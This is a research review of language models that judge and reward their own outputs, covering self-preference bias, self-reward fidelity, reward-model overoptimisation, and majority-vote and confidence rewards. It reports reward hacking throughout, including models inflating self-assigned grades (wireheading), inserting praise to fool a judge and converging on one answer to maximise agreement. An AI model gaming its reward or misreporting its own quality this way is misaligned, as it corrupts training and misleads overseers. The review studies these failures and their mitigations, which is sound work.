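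No program can check the criteria in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, so the researchers used a majority vote of five large judges as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6. Self-preference explains only part of Gemma 3 4B's 10.9 points, because the Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges also overrated its answers, by 3 to 5 points. The larger Gemma models slightly underrated their own answers.

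The Llama family showed no strong bias on HealthBench. Llama 4 Scout gave itself 2.6 extra points and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none, and both were less likely to pass their own failed answers than those of unrelated models. The two Claude models added 1.0 and 1.5 points to their own scores. Both families favoured their own programs on LiveCodeBench, however, so neither is neutral in general.

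Self-preference was also stronger in conversations about communication, emergency referrals and global health, and slightly stronger for criteria that describe a fault. The full regression shows no reliable difference between instruction-following criteria and those about accuracy or completeness, although the main text presents instruction-following criteria as relatively resistant. Agreement between judges is a better guide to which criteria are resistant. On IFEval, self-preference fell when the researchers dropped the criteria on which judges most often disagreed.

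### Telling the judge whose answer it is

A prompt for self-revision may tell the model that the draft is its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that information alone. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then graded the sets on a 7-point scale. Because the models wrote no text, their style could not identify them. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. This preference disappeared when the analysis adjusted for set quality and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets.

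Chae and colleagues then added labels, half of them false. A set labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than the same set labelled as another model's, and the true author made no measurable difference. All ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own. Six raised the scores of those sets and lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

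In a follow-up with research proposals graded out of 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

### Possible causes

**Familiar wording.** Judges may favour text to which they assign high probability, which usually includes their own output. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing only answers that were highly predictable to the judge. Self-preference persisted on LiveCodeBench, with a ratio of 1.48, but was negligible on HealthBench and absent on IFEval. Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as an explanation. Each model in their study had typical choices, which a simple classifier could trace to the right model 51% of the time (chance was 10%), but judges did not favour their own typical choices. Because the task removed wording, it cannot rule out an effect of wording.

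Llama 3.1 8B overrated itself by 18.7 points, but by only 7.2 points after Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. Rewriting may also have brought weak answers closer in quality to strong ones, which would shrink this measure even for a judge that guesses.

**Self-recognition.** Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not recognise. The difference was smaller on HealthBench and unclear on IFEval. The label experiment shows that telling a judge who wrote an answer can change the score, but it does not show that judges work out authorship from the text.

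**Shared ignorance.** A model that misunderstands a question may write a wrong answer and then accept it because of the same misunderstanding. Such a judge should be equally lenient towards another model that makes the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by matching judges with models that had reached the same wrong answer by different reasoning. Eight of the 11 judges showed no excess leniency towards their own answers. But the excess was 11.8 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, so something in their own reasoning also affected their verdicts.

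Models can also overrate answers from models with related training. Gemma 3 4B overrated its two larger relatives by 8.5 and 5.8 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was about 9 times as likely to pass a failed program from GPT-5 as one from an unrelated model, and 6 times as likely to pass one of its own, although GPT-5's errors are also harder to find. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two models from different developers on the same conversations, the models overrated themselves by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own chat versions.

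### Improving the judge

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and that models trained to reason at length did so least often. Later results are mixed. Using the evaluator-quality control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the excess for all five judges they tested on MMLU, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's excess on MATH500 from −2.8 to 18.4 points. On IFEval, extra reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy as a judge from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from about 1 to about 1.6.

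These measures differ. Chen, Wei and colleagues counted how often judges chose their own wrong answers, while the other two groups compared how judges treated their own failures with how they treated other models' failures. Reasoning can reduce errors overall while those that remain still favour the judge's own answers.

A majority vote of five judges from different developers cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4, but did not clearly improve results on IFEval. The accuracy of the individual judges mattered more than the number of model families on the panel. Most of a panel's judges are other models, so a loop that uses a panel no longer relies on self-judgement alone.

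Yang, Hu and colleagues kept a single judge but had it choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average. Splitting up the judgement does not always help, since Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges were given the criteria one at a time rather than all at once.

### Errors that a loop can exploit

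In many loops, the model that judges the candidate answers also wrote all of them, so a uniform bonus for its own work cannot change which one wins. The bonus matters if answers must pass a threshold, if some candidates come from people or other models, or if the same judge later scores a benchmark. The label effect is probably similar, because a loop would normally give every candidate the same label.

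The errors that Roytburg and colleagues subtract, by contrast, remain in a loop. Training on a wrong answer does the same damage whether the judge accepted it because of who wrote it or because the judge could not solve the problem. Errors from guessing would not build up over rounds, but Pombal and colleagues found that many errors are not guesses, and training can make these more common. On criteria that every model had failed, five judges from different developers agreed more often than chance would predict, which means that they tended to pass the same failures.

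Length may also lead models to misjudge their own answers. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs and 5.3 for the longest quarter. On HealthBench, it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10. Longer programs may be harder to check, but an optimisation loop would still reward the model for writing them. Plausible mistakes and unnecessary length vary from one answer to the next, so selection can favour them. The evidence that models generally prefer their own work is weaker, and for some judges it suggests the opposite.

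## How repeated training enlarges the judge's errors

Each round of training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly only because the judge is wrong. Researchers first measured this with frozen judges, whose weights stay fixed while the answering model trains. A frozen judge makes the same mistakes throughout training, so the damage depends on how far the model learns to exploit them. In self-rewarding training, the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, so every update also changes the judge and can make it more or less accurate.

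### Optimising against a frozen judge

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and found that its score followed a simple curve as optimisation moved the answering model away from its starting point. They measured this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is calculated by sampling answers from the optimised model, dividing each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the original, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The distance d is the square root of this divergence. Choosing the best of 4 answers gives a distance of 0.80, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 2.43.

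If R is the gain in the large model's score, the fitted curves are:

best-of-n selection: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the smaller reward model's errors erode them. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Under the second, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Distances cannot be compared between the methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain.

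Quality peaked higher with larger reward models and more training data. A larger answering model gained less from optimisation, but the gap between the proxy score and the large model's score was almost the same as for a smaller one. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. Training settled at an earlier point on the same curve, and quality at any given distance from the starting point was no higher. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

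They found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and optimisation may move the answering model by a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

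To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. When those choices contained no added noise, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Under the formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training the answering model, and they did not test self-judgement. Still, the formula suggests that extra rounds alone may not help a self-judging model, because they allow a larger K but add no outside comparisons to M.

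DPO uses no separate reward model, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it and related methods decline in a similar way when training moves the model far enough from its starting point.

### Using the model's own grade as its reward

A model that controls its own grade can raise its reward without changing its answers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested whether models learn to do this. Wireheading means interfering with the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated electrodes in their own brains.

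Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were trained with reinforcement learning under three conditions. In the first, an outside score of the answer determined the reward. In the second, the model also graded its answer, but the reward ignored the grade. In the third, the grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between their results must come from the link between grade and reward. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence.

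The effect was largest for summaries, where the outside score measured word overlap with a reference summary. When Llama's grade determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the outside score stayed near 0.05. With outside rewards, the outside score was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average outside score, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the reward did not depend on the grade. The model was therefore already badly overconfident about its summaries, and the incentive increased the inflation by about 0.37.

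Africa and Ting also prove that a model maximising this reward should always give itself full marks. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and each step into the future multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1. The proof has three steps:

1. A model that gives itself 1 every time collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No strategy can do better.
2. If the model grades honestly once, it earns at most r, which is below 1 because its answers are imperfect. Even with perfect rewards afterwards, its total is at most r + γ/(1 − γ).
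3. The first total exceeds the second by at least 1 − r, which is always positive.

For example, with γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, full marks every time add up to 10, while one honest grade reduces the total to at most 9.8.

The proof concerns the grade and does not imply that the answers must get worse. A correct answer with full marks gets the same reward as nonsense with full marks, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages correct answers. This fits the result for Mistral, which inflated its grades on arithmetic but still answered 75% of the problems correctly. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation, but part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since a model with 80% accuracy cannot overstate its accuracy by more than 20 points.

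The experiment was small, with two models, three tasks and 500 training rounds per run. It also gave the models a more direct incentive to inflate grades than most self-rewarding training does. Africa and Ting's updates made high grades themselves more probable, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained their model on its answers, so its grading changed only as a side effect. Yuan and colleagues' method also discarded pairs of answers with equal scores, so a judge that gave every answer full marks would have produced no training data.

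### When the judge and the answers change together

Whether those side effects matter is the subject of Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They define self-reward fidelity as the average agreement between the model's scores and those of an outside judge, on answers that the model currently writes:

fidelity = average of (1 − |outside score − self-assigned score|)

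When each verdict is pass or fail, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree. It can fall without any change in the judge if the model starts writing answers that are harder to assess.

The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer potentially harmful questions safely. The model wrote five answers to each question, labelled them safe or unsafe, and trained on the resulting preferences for three rounds. At the start, GPT-5, the outside judge, rated 89.9% of the model's answers as safe and agreed with 84.8% of the model's labels. Ordinary self-rewarding training raised these figures to 92.2% and 91.1%.

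Zhu and colleagues then reversed a random share of the correct labels in the first round. From the second round on, they left the model's own labels unchanged. They ran each version twice from the same first update, once with the current model as the judge and once with a frozen copy of the original model. The table gives changes in the share of safe answers, in percentage points.

| Fidelity of the first-round labels | Change in round 1 | Further change with a co-trained judge | Further change with a frozen judge |
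| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

In the third row, the model had lost only half a point after one round with corrupted labels, so a developer who checked it then would have seen little harm. The other 12.8 points were lost in later rounds, when nobody tampered with the labels, and a frozen judge prevented nearly all of that loss. These later losses did not grow steadily as fidelity fell. At 67.8% fidelity, they were 9.2 points with the co-trained judge and 0.4 with the frozen one.

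These results suggest that random errors can build up when the judge shares weights with the model being trained. With a frozen judge, the effect of the randomly reversed labels mostly ended after the first round. With shared weights, training on those labels also made the model a worse judge, and it then labelled the next round's data.

Zhu and colleagues explain the link in terms of gradients, the directions in which training changes the weights. A small step that improves the answers also improves the judge if both improvements require roughly the same change to the weights. But if misleading labels turn the answer update against the direction that would improve the judge, the step makes the judge worse. Their proof covers a single small step and does not show that the errors must compound over many rounds.

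The researchers report that training Llama 3.1 8B goes from helping to harming between about 81% and 72% fidelity. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B began with a fidelity of 71.8%, and its share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds without any tampering. When the researchers corrected enough of its mistaken labels to raise initial fidelity to between 74.6% and 77.4%, the judge sometimes improved at first, but the answers did not. With more corrections, the answers improved as well, but only for one or two rounds. The transitions for both models are in a similar range, but two related models on one task can't establish a general threshold. Manipulated training prompts could also make otherwise stable models deteriorate.

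The outside measure also has limits. GPT-5's verdicts determine both quality and fidelity, so its mistakes affect both. Replacing it with a small safety classifier in one manipulated run changed the final quality by no more than one point, which is reassuring for that run. "Quality" here means safety, and under the grading instructions a model that refused a harmless request could still pass.

### Evidence that co-training is not always harmful

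Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found little difference between using the model being trained as the judge and using a frozen copy of it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K maths problems. After each solution, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the log-probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost matching a run that used the answer key to assign rewards.

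The two sets of results are compatible, because Zhu and colleagues also found little difference when the initial labels were good. After ordinary training on safety questions, the final share of safe answers was 92.2% with the co-trained judge and 91.5% with the frozen one. Co-training did serious damage only when the early labels were less reliable. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that checking a maths solution is easier than producing one, which would give the judge an advantage from the start. They do not report fidelity, so the comparison with Zhu and colleagues' threshold is a guess.

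Their success also depended on when training stopped. In a much longer run with the co-trained judge, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer, and used phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Accuracy also peaked and then began to decline with frozen SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 models as judges, even in the shorter runs, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' curves.

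### Limiting changes to the judge

Freezing the judge is the simplest remedy, but it prevents the judge from improving. In Zhu and colleagues' ordinary run with Llama 3.1 8B, the frozen judge's fidelity remained at 84.8%, while the co-trained judge's reached 91.1%. Freezing lowered answer quality by only 0.7 points. When manipulated prompts made training unstable, the final share of safe answers was 87.7% with a frozen judge and 74.5% with a co-trained one. An intermediate option is a judge whose weights slowly follow the answering model's. Zhu and colleagues mention one such method, Co-rewarding, but do not compare it with their own.

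One proposed method keeps a single model for both answering and judging, but limits how much each update meant to improve its answers can change its verdicts. At the start of each round, the method takes 16 fixed question-and-answer pairs and calculates which directions of change in the weights would affect the model's verdicts on them. During training, it halves the part of each update that lies in those directions. The method requires no outside labels and added about 2.4% to training time.

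For Llama 3.2 3B, the model that deteriorated without any tampering, the method raised the final share of safe answers from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below the 88.6% at which the model started. For the three stronger models, the method lowered the score by 0.2 to 0.3 points in ordinary training. Under manipulated prompts, it did worse than a frozen judge on Llama 3.1 8B (85.2% against 87.7%) and better on Qwen2.5-7B (81.7% against 79.4%).

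The method cannot separate useful changes to the judge from harmful ones, so it removes both. In ordinary training with Llama 3.1 8B, about 45% of what it removed, measured by squared size, would have improved the judge and 40% would have made it worse. The effect of the rest was unclear. The results also depend on the choice of question-and-answer pairs. With manipulated prompts, pairs about safety improved the final result by 10.7 points on safety questions, but by only about 3 points on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

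### Weighting by consistency

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) let the judge change but reduce the influence of unstable rankings. They score answers using token probabilities, as in DICE, because they found that written grades worked poorly for models with about 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model and the previous round's model both rank five answers to every prompt. The consistency rate C is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts.

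Training then uses each preference pair in both directions. The preference for the top answer over the bottom one has a weight of C, and the reverse preference has a weight of 1 − C. If the two models agree on 80% of pairs, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If they agree on half, the weights are equal, and the model learns to favour neither answer.

Wang, He and colleagues used answer keys to test the method on four multiple-choice question sets and GSM8K. The table gives average accuracy after two rounds of preference training. The external judge was a separate reward model that also had access to correct answers.

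| Training | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Self-rewarding | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Self-rewarding with a manually chosen C | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| External judge | 82.1% | 59.4% |

CREAM prevented the 9-point fall seen in Llama 2 under ordinary self-rewarding training. Most of that protection came from simply weakening the preferences, since a manually chosen C worked nearly as well as a measured one. Measuring consistency made more difference for Llama 3, where CREAM also beat the external judge. For Llama 2, the external judge led by almost 9 points, which suggests that the model mainly lacked accurate information about which answers were right. The training prompts came from the same five collections as the test questions, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

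Successive judges can also agree because they repeat the same mistake. Under CREAM, they agreed on 73% of pairs in one comparison and 92% in the next, but ranking accuracy did not exceed 70% in tests. Weighting by consistency should reduce the effect of unstable errors, such as arbitrary choices between similar answers. But if two successive judges both prefer longer answers, they will agree, and CREAM will give that preference a high weight in training.

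Zhu and colleagues' tests suggest that CREAM slows the decline in safe answers but may not stop it. After ordinary training with Llama 3.2 3B, 56.4% of answers were safe with CREAM and 45.4% without it, both far below the starting share.

### Adding known answers and rule-based checks

A small number of known answers can protect accuracy better than extra judges. Rentschler and Roberts added three frozen models from other developers to the self-judge and averaged the rewards. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found ways of writing that most judges accepted. They then used a single self-judge again and included the correct answer in its instructions for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run when 10% of the problems had known answers, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

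This worked on grade-school maths, where an answer can be checked by comparing one number. The known answers presumably helped because the tricks that earned a "Yes" on other problems failed when the judge had the correct answer. A model that could recognise which problems had known answers might learn to behave differently on them, but the experiment did not test this.

Outside labels can also show when a model is deteriorating. Zhu and colleagues could distinguish a healthy model from a deteriorating one using samples of just 32 labelled answers, which gave average estimated fidelities of 90.5% and 73.3% respectively. The standard deviations were 3.0 and 4.3 points, so detecting small declines would need larger samples. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping training when accuracy on separate problems begins to fall avoids the collapse, but leaves the judge as easy to exploit as before.

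In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team describes a similar problem in training its own model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A language-model judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. During reinforcement learning, the model began to put praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The scores rose, but the predictions were no more accurate.

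The team made three changes. For some of the data, a program marks the prediction as pass or fail. The judge's instructions now separate predictable content, which must match the real output exactly, from details such as timestamps that no model could reproduce. Praise in the predictable parts therefore does not raise the score. Finally, a program extracts the prediction before it is judged, so praise in the model's reasoning does not affect the score.

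The team combines the judge's score and the program's result in a ratio of 9 to 1. If this ratio weights two scores for the same prediction, the program has a modest influence. Both scores have a maximum of 25, so passing the program's check would add 2.5 points, while praise that raised all five of the judge's marks by one would add 4.5. The program alone might then be too weak to remove the incentive for self-praise, and training would have to rely heavily on the exact-match rule to prevent it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training with the combined reward was stable, but does not measure how much each safeguard reduced self-praise.

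## Using agreement or confidence as the reward

Self-praise in an answer can inflate its score only if a judge reads the answer. Agreement and confidence methods don't use a judge, so they avoid this problem. But both measure how strongly the model favours an answer, so training on them strengthens the model's existing preferences, whether or not the answers it favours are correct.

### Rewarding the most common answer

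Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without access to the correct answers. For each question:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the label, even if fewer than half of the solutions reach it.
3. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
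4. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more probable.

The updated model then generates the answers for the next round of voting. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, which is easier, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. Llama 3.1 8B improved less, from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024 and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Training on one benchmark also improved Qwen's results on others, so the model was not just memorising its answers to the test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen's accuracy fell slightly.

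The AIME result is surprising because the first votes picked the right answer only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues explain it by "lucky hits". Suppose the correct answer is 15, and ten solutions give 12 three times, 15 once and six other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 12, but the six other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0. Counted this way, 92% of the initial rewards on AIME were correct.

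However, a high share of correct rewards does not guarantee useful training. In the example, the only solutions with a reward of 1 are wrong, and the one correct solution gets 0, so training would make 12 more common and 15 rarer.

The gains also depended on what the model could already do. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. On the easiest, the average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so some of the untrained model's solutions may have hit that limit before reaching an answer.

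### Rewarding confidence

A confidence reward can be computed from a single solution. In the formulas below, the solution has T tokens, the vocabulary has V possible tokens, and pₜ(j) is the probability of token j at step t. The first two rewards use the whole distribution at each step, and the third uses only the tokens the model wrote.

- Self-certainty = −(1/TV) × Σₜ Σⱼ log(V × pₜ(j)). This is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model rules more of them out.
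- Negative token entropy = (1/T) × Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j) × log pₜ(j). It reaches its maximum, zero, when the model is certain of every token.
- Sequence probability = the product of the probabilities of the T tokens in the solution.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems and compared the result with models rewarded for matching the answer key or the majority vote.

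| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training with self-certainty as the reward produced maths scores close to those from training with an answer key, and higher scores on the two coding tests, although the training problems contained no code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty transfers better because it rewards the whole solution and not just the final answer. Other researchers dispute some of the scores that studies of this kind report for models before training. In this study, a smaller model scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, when it mostly produced repetitive text.

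*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that Intuitor's reward, self-certainty, can keep rising while its accuracy falls. Self-certainty is averaged over tokens, so a solution can score highly even if the model was unsure of a few of them, and one wrong token can ruin a calculation.

### Why the favourite answer wins

He and colleagues worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a single problem. They start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which the update tries to maximise:

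average reward − β × KL divergence from the current model

The constant β sets the cost of moving away from the current model. The best possible update multiplies the probability of each solution by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solutions with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so the update multiplies their probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling. The other solutions have a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. If the majority answer has probability p, one full update gives:

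new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

When β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.40 and the right answer 0.35, and spreads the remaining 0.25 over other wrong answers. The first update raises the leading answer's probability to 0.40 × 2.72 / (0.40 × 2.72 + 0.60) ≈ 0.64.

| | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
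| Leading wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Right answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Other wrong answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The first row is also the average reward, and the second is the model's accuracy on this problem. The reward more than doubles while accuracy falls almost to zero. If the right answer had started at 0.40, accuracy would have risen to 0.93. In both cases, probability moves towards answers the model already favoured, which researchers call sharpening.

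He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that every update raises its probability by more than a negligible amount. The first assumption requires a large number of votes. With only eight votes in the example, the right answer would get more votes than the leading wrong one about 36% of the time, and a few such wins early on could reverse the outcome.

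Real training takes one step per round of voting, and each step moves only part of the way to the full update. When He and colleagues trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 votes per step, the majority answer to each problem stayed the same throughout. Its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to between 18% and 40% after ten steps, and to at least 98.5% after 50.

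The formula predicts the direction of training better than its speed. The main experiments had no KL penalty, and one test added a penalty with β = 0.005. At that value, a single full update would move nearly all the probability to the majority answer.

Rewards based on entropy or sequence probability also favour outputs to which the model already gives high probability, and He et al. sketch a similar argument for them. Self-certainty doesn't fit the argument exactly, because an improbable solution can still include steps where the model's probability was concentrated on a few options.

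### Early gains and later collapse

Sharpening can raise accuracy when the model's most likely answer is correct but the model does not yet give it consistently. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 competition maths problems, with eight votes per problem. At first, accuracy on three separate maths tests matched or exceeded that of a model trained with the answer key, but it later fell while the reward kept rising.

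Tuning mostly changed when the model collapsed. With 32 votes per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight votes or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. More votes identify the model's most common answer more reliably, but according to He and colleagues they also push the model more strongly towards that answer. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. When the researchers combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

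The five rewards they tested failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority votes and self-certainty lost accuracy slowly and did not collapse within one pass.
- **Short answers.** Sequence probability favours brevity. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, and twenty have a product of 0.12, so the model learned to write less.
- **Repetition.** Token entropy and the average log-probability of the written tokens are both averages, so predictable filler improves them. The model padded its solutions with repeated text.

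Some models lasted much longer than others. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, whereas a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 remained stable throughout. He et al. propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with an answer key. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more, though the sample was small, with seven models from three families. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training would have needed.

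Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had earlier reported a more extreme failure. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, using majority vote among the model's own answers as the reward. On two sets, it reached about the same peak accuracy as with an answer key. On the third, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that answer-key training eventually reached, and then fell sharply. After the collapse, the model wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

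Giving the same answer to every problem earns the maximum reward, because the votes are always unanimous. The theorem by He et al. does not predict this behaviour, because if the model's answers to each problem converged to the initial majority answer for that problem, they would still differ between problems.

### Effects of one problem on another

He and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, with average log-probability as the reward. When the model always chose the most probable token, training changed two answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model only became more certain of the answer it already had.

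Training on one problem can still correct the model's answers to another. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward solution was usually wrong, and trained the model on each one separately. The model then correctly solved two other problems it had been getting wrong. This was a favourable test, since training directly on those two problems had also corrected the model's answers to them.

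A second experiment used 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another set of competition problems. The wrong labels can't have taught the model the right answers, but they may have taught it to present answers in the expected format. He and colleagues mention this as an earlier explanation for the first gains from confidence rewards.

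The strongest evidence that training can do more than sharpen comes from comparing accuracy after training with the accuracy of the initial majority vote. If training never changed the majority answer to any problem, accuracy afterwards could not exceed that of the initial vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vote of 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time before training, while single answers were right 68.1% of the time afterwards. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, though only a problem-by-problem audit could identify them. He et al. label the test AIME 2024, but the score after training is identical to the one Zuo et al. report for AMC, so the label is probably a mistake.

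### Why small sets of problems are safer

Influence between problems can also do harm, depending on how many problems there are. In 600 steps of majority-vote training, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Training on the 40 AMC problems remained stable and also improved accuracy on AIME. These results support the use Zuo and colleagues intended, which is adapting a model to a small set of test questions.

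Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems stops by itself, because once the votes on every problem are unanimous, all solutions get the same reward and the model has nothing left to learn from. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model can still increase its agreement, and it can easily do so by giving the same answer to every problem.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns the effect of size into a formula. In a simplified model with two possible answers and three votes per problem, each problem has one parameter of its own. All problems also share a parameter that moves every answer in the same direction, as a preference for a particular number might. With N problems, each private parameter receives 1/N of the training, while the shared one receives the signal from all of them. In a larger set, problems therefore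 take longer to settle on their own answers, and a chance imbalance in the shared parameter has more time to grow. In simulations, the whole set collapsed onto one answer when N exceeded roughly:

N = 2.6 / (λ² × G)

Here λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each problem, and G shrinks as the model's initial confidence rises. Suppose λ is 0.1. If the model gives its preferred answers a probability of 62%, G is 0.51 and the limit is about 500 problems. At 75%, G is 0.026 and the limit is about 10,000. Above 79%, this model never collapses. The value of λ is arbitrary, so it is a coincidence that 500 is close to the threshold in He and colleagues' experiments.

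Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made collapse return. However, forecasts for individual runs were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

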